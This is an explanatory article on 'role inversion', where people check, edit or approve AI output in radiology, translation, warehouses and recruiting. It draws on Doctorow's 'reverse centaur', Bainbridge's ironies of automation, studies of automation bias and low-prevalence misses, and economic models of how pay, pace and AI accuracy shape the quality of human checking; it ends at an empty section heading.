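# When People Become Assistants to AI Systems in Skilled Work

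## What does it mean for a person to become an AI system's assistant?

Some radiologists (doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans) read a chest X-ray and decide what it shows before opening the AI system's findings as a second opinion. Others start with a finished report written by the AI system, compare it with the image, change what looks wrong and sign it. Both groups may use the same software, and both put their name to the result, but only the first has to reach a view before seeing the AI system's answer.

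The second radiologist's position is an example of role inversion, in which an AI system makes the first judgement or sets the task, and a person carries out, checks or approves it. The process is an AI-first workflow when the AI's output exists before the person has formed a judgement. Speed is one reason employers want such a workflow. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied one in a 12-hospital American health system. A model drafted a report within seconds of each X-ray, and radiologists checked and edited it instead of dictating from scratch. Across 11,980 X-rays, their average reporting time was about 160 seconds, compared with 189 before, and colleagues who did not know which reports had begun as drafts found no difference in accuracy. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation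 in clinical practice* describes a workflow that takes about three seconds from sending the image to pasting the AI's report into the radiologist's software.

### Executing, checking, and approving in name only

An executor carries out the system's instructions. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) take Amazon's warehouses as the most prominent civilian case. Handheld devices show workers what to collect and where to find it. The software stores goods wherever makes collection quicker instead of giving them fixed places, so workers could not find a product without the device. The job still needs workers' hands and eyes, but the software decides what they do next.

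A checker reviews the system's output before it takes effect and can change it. In the American hospitals, the radiologists' edits came to 31 words for every 100 the model had written in the median chest report, and 63 in the median report on other parts of the body. Some of those edits were probably matters of style, but it would be hard to make so many without reading the draft.

Approval in name only looks the same from outside, because a person still signs off. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, by the science-fiction novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow, gives an example. In 2025 the publisher Hearst put out a summer reading guide full of books that a chatbot had invented. The freelance writer credited on the list was almost the sole author of a 64-page supplement, a job that would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow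 does not know whether anyone told the writer to use AI, but he infers from the workload that no one could have done the job without it or checked the results properly.

That writer took part in the process but exercised little human oversight, if oversight means being able to understand, question, correct or stop an AI system's decisions. A job title doesn't show whether someone has that ability, because an employer can turn a checker into a nominal approver by raising the number of cases per hour, without changing the job description.

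### Four questions that identify role inversion

People have long used machines at work without becoming their assistants. One can distinguish role inversion from ordinary tool use by asking who judges first, who sets the pace, who can refuse without penalty, and who is answerable for the result.

The order of judgement matters even when the person is formally free to disagree with the AI system. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI system's findings together with the image, while the rest had to record a provisional reading first. Only the order differed between the two groups. Those who read the image first agreed with the AI system less often, whether it was right or wrong. They seldom revised their provisional reading afterwards, and they took no longer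 over the task. The sample was small, and the order made little difference for life-threatening findings.

Automation's effect on the pace of work is easiest to see in warehouses. In *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021), a post on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow quotes the *Financial Times* journalist Sarah O'Connor, who says that a worker walking the aisles picks roughly 100 items an hour, while a worker in the automated system picks more than 300. The robots' speed determines the higher rate.

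A person has to be free to refuse the system in practice as well as formally. A driver can ignore a car's warning that it is drifting out of lane. An Amazon van driver, by contrast, must use nine apps that score braking, swerving and similar behavior, according to Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026). People who check a system's output and have full authority to overrule it are in a position similar to the van driver's if each disagreement takes ten minutes and they have a quota to meet.

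Being answerable for the work is a sign that a person has become a tool's assistant only when that person controls neither the order of the work nor its pace. Surgeons, for example, answer for what they do with a scalpel but are not its assistants. In a December 2025 speech, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, also published on Pluralistic, Doctorow imagines two ways a hospital might buy the same radiology software. In one, radiologists who now read 100 X-rays a day get an instant second opinion and look again wherever the AI system disagrees, even if that means reading only 98. In the other, the hospital dismisses nine in ten radiologists, and the rest approve the software's diagnoses at superhuman speed and take the blame for whatever it misses. Doctorow uses Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for the second job.

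Real cases are often mixed. In the hospitals that Huang and colleagues studied, the machine judged first and the radiologist was answerable, but the radiologist could choose not to open the template containing the machine's draft. Huang and colleagues compare the work to a senior doctor editing a trainee's report, and nobody would call the senior doctor the trainee's assistant. So a person does not become an assistant just because the AI judges first. The checker becomes an assistant in the full sense when they also lose control over the pace of the work and the ability to refuse.

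### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow calls a person in that position a reverse centaur. In chess, "centaur" meant a human player paired with software, and it has since become a general term for a person whom a machine assists. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) defines the centaur arrangement by its division of labour, in which the human frames the problem, directs the work and keeps final authority. By February 2021, Doctorow was using "reverse centaur" for a system in which the machine uses the human for support. One of the first examples was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for low-paid piecework on small mental tasks that software could not yet do.

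Cory Doctorow's book about this idea, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out in June 2026. Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) quotes its definition of a reverse centaur as "a human who is conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine". The word "conscripted" matters because Doctorow uses the lack of choice to explain why people disagree so sharply about whether AI tools are any good. According to the summary in Publishers Weekly's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he argues that people who praise the tools chose when and how to use them, while those who call them useless had them imposed.

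The problem with the term is that it usually comes with two claims, neither of which implies the other. The first is about power. Doctorow, quoted in ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, says that what counts is "the power relationships of the people who use the device". The second is about accuracy. The book maintains that "chatbots just can't do workers' jobs". But an employer could exhaust people by making them check an excellent system, and a poor system does little harm to someone who is free to ignore it. Doctorow's *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (2022), on Pluralistic, concedes as much about the van driver, saying that driver and machine together do more than either could alone.

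The technology writer Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, calls the reverse centaur analogy phenomenal but thinks the view of AI behind it is badly mistaken. Miessler argues that the jobs are going away permanently because machines will be able to do them. Sparrow and Henschke, writing about military ethics, call the same arrangement, with the machine directing the person, a minotaur, after the creature with a human body and a bull's head. They argue that where machines make better judgments than people, there will often be an ethical imperative to put the machine in command, for instance to prevent soldiers from firing on their own side. Their civilian example is long-haul trucking, where software chooses the routes and monitors the drivers, an arrangement they credit with reducing road deaths.

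The accuracy claim has also become harder to defend. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) documents that leading systems passed human expert baselines on a growing range of bounded, well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026, though people kept an advantage in long projects and unfamiliar problems. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reviews one large study in which evaluators accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' own.

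Doctorow has a tactical reason for keeping the claims together. Patients who believe the machine reads scans well may side with the hospital against its radiologists, so he wants critics to stress that the product will be worse. A better reason, which would hold even if the machine were very good, is that patients depend on the combined accuracy of the machine and its checker, and the employer's decisions about pace and staffing affect how well the checker can work. Psychologists were studying that problem in control rooms forty years ago.

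### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. The paper starts from a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates as many tasks as possible and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection that the designer could not work out how to automate. Hollnagel and Dekker, in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), take Bainbridge's "irony" to mean a solution that expands the problem it was meant to solve.

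The person typically keeps two duties, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough only watching may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and the alarm means that something unusual is happening, so taking over demands more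 skill than ordinary running did.

Watching the system is no easier, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone must notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. The employer installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so too quickly to follow, the operator can only judge whether its answer looks acceptable.

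Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was unrealistic, having them practice on a simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training operators.

The argument about practice applies well to someone signing AI-written reports, at least for judgement. In aviation, the field with the longest record, Margondai and colleagues report that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The argument about takeover applies less well, because a radiologist has the whole image on the screen and isn't dealing with an emergency like an overheating reactor. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time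 pressure, which makes the pace of the work even more important.

### Terms for errors and for lost skill

Several terms in this field come from the problems Bainbridge described. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Unlike a complacent checker, a biased one may look carefully and still defer to the system.

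Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Some authors use the term never-skilling for beginners who fail to acquire a skill because the machine does the work that would have taught them. Bainbridge worried about both. She suspected that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

The remaining terms are proportions, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans, and 100 of the patients have the disease.

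| | System reports disease | System reports no disease |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the disease | 90 | 10 |
| 900 patients without it | 90 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or reader detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy, here 810 of 900, also 90%. The system missed ten patients and raised 90 false alarms, making 100 errors in total. A checker then reviews all 1,000 results and corrects 60 of the errors. The catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the checker corrects, is therefore 60%. The checker also changes 18 of the 900 correct results into errors, a wrongful override rate of 2%. The hospital is left with 58 errors instead of 100, of which 40 are uncorrected and 18 are new. Automation bias could explain some of the 40, for instance if the checker passed over a tumour because the system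 hadn't flagged it.

When a disease is rare, high specificity can make a system look better than it is. A system that never raised an alarm would have a specificity of 100% and miss every case. Huang and colleagues also tested whether their model could pick out unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. Among 97,651 X-rays, it flagged 24 of the 33 such cases, a sensitivity of 72.7%, with a specificity of 99.9%.

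## Why do employers put the AI first and the person second?

Editing a draft usually takes less time than writing one, and employers pay for that time. At a labour cost of $2 a minute, the 29 seconds per X-ray that radiologists saved in the 12-hospital American study would be worth nearly a dollar an image. An employer can save more by giving the person checking the AI's work less time. More errors then get through, and how much that matters to the employer depends on who pays for them.

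### What a check is worth

Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to do a task by hand, at $2 a minute, and makes a mistake in 1% of cases. An AI system does the same task at almost no cost but makes a mistake in 3% of cases. A 2-minute review catches 40% of the system's mistakes, and a 6-minute review catches 80%. If each remaining mistake causes a loss of L dollars, the average cost of a case is the cost of labour plus the expected loss.

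| Way of working | Errors left per 1,000 cases | Cost per case | Cost if L is $500 | Cost if L is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 10 minutes | 10 | 20 + 0.01L | $25 | $70 |
| AI, no review | 30 | 0.03L | $15 | $150 |
| AI, 2-minute review | 18 | 4 + 0.018L | $13 | $94 |
| AI, 6-minute review | 6 | 12 + 0.006L | $15 | $42 |

The longer review costs $8 more than the shorter one and prevents 12 more errors per 1,000 cases. It therefore pays for itself only if the employer bears more than $8 ÷ 0.012, or about $667, per error. By the same reasoning, the 2-minute review beats no review at all only above about $333. (These sums leave out wrongful overrides, which a full account of the final error rate has to include.)

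Now suppose that each error does $5,000 of harm, but the employer bears only $500 of it and patients or customers bear the rest. The employer will choose the 2-minute review, which costs it $13 a case. Counting everyone's losses, that review costs $94 a case, which is more than twice the cost of the longer review and also more than the cost of doing the work by hand. Although nobody in this example is careless or wrong about the AI system's accuracy, the employer has no financial reason to pay for the other four minutes of review unless the courts, a regulator or lost business raise its share of the loss.

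Employers can also pass the cost to the checker. If the employer pays a flat $4 per case, a checker who takes six minutes instead of two works the extra four unpaid and earns about 67 cents a minute. If the employer also penalizes missed errors, the $667 threshold applies to the checker instead of the employer, and the checker will do the unpaid work if a mistake could cost them more than that. Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) describes this happening to translators who correct machine output. Agencies set lower rates because they assume the machine makes the work faster. When it doesn't, the translator can either put in more time at a loss or risk their reputation by doing a worse job. If the employer also sets the number of cases per hour, the checker can't take the extra time, and the penalty only shifts the cost of mistakes from the employer to the checker.

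The table leaves out the cost of making the AI system usable and the value of people's corrections to the system's owner. Margondai and colleagues point out that the cost of specifying the task, verifying the output and fitting it into the rest of the work is also missing from a widely repeated claim that models complete professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply. That claim counts only the cost of running the model. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) observes that each correction is good training data because it pairs a machine's error with a person's repair. Translators' pay hardly reflects that value.

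### Who gets the hard problems

Employers can give people jobs other than checking an AI's work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) study how AI changes the division of work between routine and difficult tasks. They start from an older economic theory of why firms have hierarchies. In this theory, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt each job first. When they get stuck, they ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, who handles only the problems workers can't solve.

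The solver's time limits how many workers one solver can support. If answering a question takes a fraction h of the solver's time, and workers solve a share z of their problems alone, one solver can support 1 ÷ (h(1 − z)) workers. When h is one half, a solver can support four workers who solve half of their problems alone, or ten who solve four-fifths of them alone.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge, which can do whatever a person at that level can do. Computing power is plentiful, so people's time is still the scarce resource. What happens next depends on how good the AI is:

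- A basic AI knows about as much as a worker did before. It makes routine work cheap, so firms want more solvers to handle the exceptions, and the most knowledgeable workers move up to become solvers.
- An advanced AI knows about as much as a solver did. It makes expert help cheap, so firms want more people to carry out routine jobs with that help, and the least knowledgeable solvers move down to become workers.

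The first outcome is AI-first but leaves the person in the senior role. The second is closer to role inversion, since people do the ordinary work and the machine handles what is too hard for them. In a rich country with a highly educated workforce, a system may count as basic and push people towards harder problems, while in a poorer country the same system may count as advanced and push them into routine work.

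Someone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always loses, because the AI is a perfect substitute for them. The most knowledgeable people always gain in the main version of the model, because they can apply their expertise to the work of many cheap agents. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. A basic AI can hurt them indirectly, because the best solvers move to supervising machines and human workers are left with less knowledgeable people to ask. Ide and Talamàs see a parallel in investment banking, where an earlier study found that junior analysts lost contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors.

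These results apply to an AI that can work by itself. An AI that can only give advice, as a co-pilot, does not compete with the least knowledgeable people for routine work, and they gain the most. Ide and Talamàs illustrate their model with knowledge spread evenly across the population, h at one half and the AI's knowledge at 0.85. With those settings, their wage formulas give the least knowledgeable person about 0.36 units of output before AI arrives, 0.43 with an autonomous AI and 0.85 with a co-pilot. The most knowledgeable person earns about 1.6 before AI arrives, 2 with an autonomous AI and less than 2 with a co-pilot.

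Total output is higher when the AI works autonomously, so firms have a reason to let it do the work even where weaker workers would be better off if it only gave advice. There is some evidence for both patterns. In a customer-support centre, an AI assistant raised the productivity of less skilled agents and did little for experienced ones. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for executives rose, though a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes.

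Two of the model's assumptions may make AI look more benign than it is. The first is that there is always more work than people and machines can do, so nobody becomes unemployed. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption and let computing power outstrip the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. The second is that AI agents pass on exactly the problems they cannot solve, whereas a real system may return a wrong answer that looks right.

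### When better AI makes results worse

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) treats the decision to check an AI's answers as the worker's. The worker can do the task by hand or delegate it to the AI. A worker who delegates also chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and redoes the task if they find an error. Both the worker and the institution want the task to succeed, but the institution has more at stake, while the worker puts in most of the effort.

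After delegation, the chance of success is

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

where p_a is the chance that the AI gets the task right, p_w is the chance that the worker does, and φ is the chance that the check detects an AI error. In the paper's main example the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A check that detects half of the errors raises the success rate to 78%. A check that detects fewer than 38% leaves the pair less accurate than the worker would have been alone.

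Workers either do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the basic model, partial delegation is never the best choice, so a small change in a worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can make them switch from one option to another. This can happen without laziness or misplaced trust, because the worker is only weighing effort against results.

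This leads to the paper's most surprising result, that improving the AI can lower the quality of work by people who verify poorly. In the paper's example, a worker can do the task quickly by hand, with an effort of 1 and a 75% success rate, but cannot spot the AI's errors at all. Success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating without a check would save the worker 1 in effort but lose 14 × 0.10, or 1.4, in expected results, so the worker keeps doing the task by hand. When the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss falls to 0.7, less than the effort saved, and the worker delegates. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the worker's value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 6.2, below the paper's passing standard of 6.4.

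With these numbers, the problem exists only when the AI's accuracy is between about 68% and 74%. Systems in this range are dangerous because they are good enough to tempt people but still worse than the people using them. At about 74%, the AI is almost as good as the worker, and beyond that point the institution gains from the switch even though nobody is checking.

Employers can make the problem worse by limiting the time for each task. In a study by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, such limits can make careful checking or manual work impossible, so workers delegate more to the AI. Workers who overestimate the AI also delegate more. Paying workers to check the AI's work reduces unchecked delegation when the employer can observe the checking. Paying them more for successful results has mixed effects.

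The paper also fits the model to one clinician from an existing set of chest X-ray data. Across 38 cases, the clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings 44.7% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone and 39.5% for the clinician using the AI. However, the clinician took about a third less time with the AI. One person's results on 38 cases prove little about radiologists, but they show why the choice can appeal to a manager, who will see the time savings well before anyone counts the missed findings.

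### What happened to translators' pay

In machine translation post-editing, an agency first translates a text by machine, then sends the result to a freelancer to correct. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, one large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video for translating subtitles from scratch, but cut the rate to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing.

The best figures on rates come from *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. At the lower rate, a translator must process two-thirds more text per hour to earn the same income. The subtitle translator would have to work more than three times as fast.

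Some translators doubt that they can work faster at all. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means studying the original and the machine's version together, which he said is two or three times harder than translating. Others do find post-editing faster, but when they are paid per word, they earn less for their time if a text is slow to correct. Most of the Swiss and Belgian freelancers would rather charge by the hour. Some Swiss freelancers do, and they charge direct clients about 90 francs an hour, roughly their rate for revising another person's translation. In Belgium, post-editing work comes mainly from agencies, which usually set a price per word. The difference suggests that pay for post-editing depends on bargaining power as well as on the technology.

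The Belgian report from the same project, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), found that only 21% of translators were satisfied with their pay for post-editing for agencies, the lowest figure in the survey. Agency rates for ordinary translation had stayed at about €0.10 a word since 2018, so they had fallen after inflation.

The loss of status is harder to measure. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes translators who used to be responsible for a whole text and are now given fragments to "fix" that the client regards as mostly finished. In the *Translators Work Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025*, people who did more post-editing reported less control at work, lower wellbeing and less fair pay. They also enjoyed post-editing more than others, perhaps because people who dislike it avoid it. In a January 2026 article, ITI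 attributes much of the difference in translators' experience to working conditions. Those who faced unclear rates and had little control over how the work was organised were more likely to consider leaving, while those with steady work and transparent terms felt more fairly paid.

Low pay may also make the checking worse. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people are taking their place. If so, agencies are losing the people who verify well. In the delegation model, these are the people who make AI-assisted work better than unaided work.

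Some survey findings are more positive. Girletti and Lefer found that 64% of the Belgian freelancers and 73% of the Swiss were satisfied with their jobs overall. They also cite a 2024 European survey in which about 70% of 600 respondents said their rates had risen or held steady. All these surveys rely on volunteers, so they may miss translators who have already left. American employment data, which cover only employees, agree with the more negative surveys. Translators' share of all jobs has fallen almost 20% from its peak, and their typical wage is now below the average for the whole economy.

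### The case for putting the AI first

The table of costs assumes that the task will be done in any case. Where staff are short, the alternative may be a long wait or no service at all. Suppose 200 cases arrive each day and one expert has 480 minutes for them. At the rates in the earlier example, the expert can do 48 by hand or review 80 AI outputs at 6 minutes each. With 2-minute reviews, the expert gets through all 200 in 400 minutes but misses three or four errors. Whether that is better depends on what happens to the 120 people who would have to wait if each review took 6 minutes. A hospital with a long queue could reasonably prefer the shorter reviews even if it bore the full cost of every mistake.

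Employers can also help cause a labor shortage. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) links low pay for post-editing to anecdotal reports of translators leaving the industry and to claims of a "talent crunch" in subtitling. An agency facing such a shortage could hire more people by raising pay.

A stronger argument is that AI widens access to translation. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, in nearly 250 languages. Human translators could never have done most of that work at a price the users would pay. Cheap translation also need not end the profession. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), in the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, reports that machines alone now complete nearly 30% of translation tasks in China, and that people edit the machine's output in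 another 40% or so. The country's translation workforce of nearly seven million is still growing by 0.9% a year, although the industry's recorded output fell in 2025.

As the systems improve, even a short check will often cost more than it saves. If the AI in the earlier example erred in 1% of cases instead of 3%, the 2-minute review would be worth paying for only if each error cost more than $1,000, and the 6-minute review would be the better choice only above $2,000 per error. Some companies have already stopped paying for post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine's version. They may well be right to do so for a product listing or an internal memo. But the experts Colliander cites warn that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter, so a company's satisfaction is weak evidence that its translations are accurate.

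## How much protection can a human check give?

A person who checks an AI system's work removes some errors and adds others. If the system errs in a share e of cases, and the checker has a catch rate of c and a wrongful override rate of f, the final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the errors the checker lets through, and the second counts the errors the checker introduces. The table shows what happens to 10,000 cases when a checker catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct answers.

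| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors caught | New errors | Errors left | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 | 7.8% |
| 3% | 300 | 120 | 194 | 374 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 | 2.6% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but the check lowers a 10% error rate to 7.8% and raises a 1% error rate to about 2.6%. This is because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. The check breaks even when the system's error rate, e, equals f ÷ (c + f), which here is about 4.8%.

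In the earlier cost example, which used the same 3% system, a 2-minute review that caught 40% of errors was the cheapest option for an employer who bore $500 per error. If the reviewers also made 2% of the correct answers wrong, that employer would pay $4 a case and end up with more errors than with no review. With a system that errs in 1% of cases, a checker who catches 40% of the errors will add more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about one correct answer in 250.

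### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. With the 1% system, the checker catches 40 errors and introduces 198, so the check does more good than harm only if a caught error would have been at least about five times as harmful as a new one. That may well be true in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, but it is less plausible for a translated product listing.

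A check can also affect how many errors there are to catch. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the Harvard researcher Dell'Acqua points out that websites now help job applicants tailor their CVs to get past screening software, and that firms may want a person to pick out the gamed ones. Applicants have less reason to game the software if they expect a person to read their CVs. If an employer removes a checker because they rarely correct anything, the system's error rate may therefore rise.

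The catch rate also depends on which errors the system makes. An X-ray ambiguous enough to mislead the AI may mislead the radiologist too. If 70 of the system's 100 errors are in cases that the checker would also have got wrong, careful checking will catch at most 30. A person's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor predictor of their catch rate.

Some errors are also easier to see than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of these planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. On average, they agreed much less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings, but this made little difference to how often they revised their ratings, which they did 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when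 it was right.

### Why people catch fewer errors as systems improve

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applied to watching displays where very little happens. When an AI system is more accurate, its checker has fewer errors to react to, so checking becomes more like watching such a display.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice an automated system's failures when they have other work to do. Forty people used a flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They had to notice when it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low through four half-hour sessions for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability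 were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

The experiment suggests that people stop watching a machine once its behavior becomes predictable, at least when they are busy. Participants whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not prove that a better machine makes people less careful. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

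People also miss more of what they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 experiment in which the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images of baggage for a target. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for checking AI output because AI systems make many kinds of errors. Even if one output in a hundred is wrong, a particular kind of error may appear only once in several thousand outputs.

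*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the best summary of this research, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not measurably change. This shift was about as large in professional searchers as in novices. The true shift may be smaller than the pooled average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and few people who check AI systems at work get feedback that quickly.

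A checker who becomes less willing to object will catch fewer errors but also wrongly override fewer correct answers. The standard model of signal detection, which represents correct and incorrect outputs as two overlapping bell curves, gives the best trade-off. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, a checker who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct answers is doing almost as well as their ability allows. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the same person would do best to object only when almost certain it is wrong. They would then catch about 5% of the errors and wrongly override about 0.03% of the correct answers, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.98%.

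If all errors are equally bad, a person checking a very accurate system is right to let nearly everything through. It makes sense to be reluctant to report a rare target unless missing one does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does in airports and cancer clinics. The checker can improve on the system's accuracy only by becoming much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and trying to be more suspicious will not achieve that.

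In the delegation model by Huang and colleagues, the benefit of a given amount of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, but the effort is the same however good the AI is. In the earlier example, success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who can redo a task with an effort of 1 and a 75% chance of success. Finding an error is therefore worth 14 × 0.75 − 1, or 9.5. A check that takes an effort of 0.5 and detects half of the errors is worthwhile only if the AI errs in more than about 10.5% of cases. An employer who wants careful checking below that error rate has to pay for it. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Bastani and Cachon have shown that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

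Finally, the AI's answer can anchor the checker's, as it did for the veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a similar problem in mammography, where readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Even an attentive, well-paid checker may catch only a small share of the AI's errors once anchored.

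### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each and asked them to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications were based on an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

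| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

(These are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.)

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than the others. They did not open significantly more of the information in each application, so the extra time is the only clear sign that they put in more effort.

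Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI made less accurate judgments than those with the weaker one, but the evidence is thin. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points and only borderline significant. Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, goes further and reports that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, although in Dell'Acqua's results they did slightly better than those with no AI.

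The gap between the recruiters and the AI alone was larger. The better AI was right about 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a recommendation either corrects an error or creates one, so the figures imply roughly 8 corrections and 18 new errors per 100 applications. The recruiters accepted about half of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected about a fifth of its correct ones. Even recruiters who knew their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes. With the 75% AI, recruiters corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

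Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model in which accuracy falls and then rises as the machine improves. People do all the work when the machine is useless, and a perfect machine needs no help, but with a fairly good machine people may stop trying while it still makes mistakes. The model assumes that people who make an effort always get the right answer, so distrusting the machine can never make the result worse. These recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help, and their distrust lowered their accuracy. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes do better with a lower-quality AI that keeps people engaged, but on this task a firm would have done even better using the 85% AI without a recruiter.

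More experienced recruiters did better than others with the weak AI but worse with the perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgment.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

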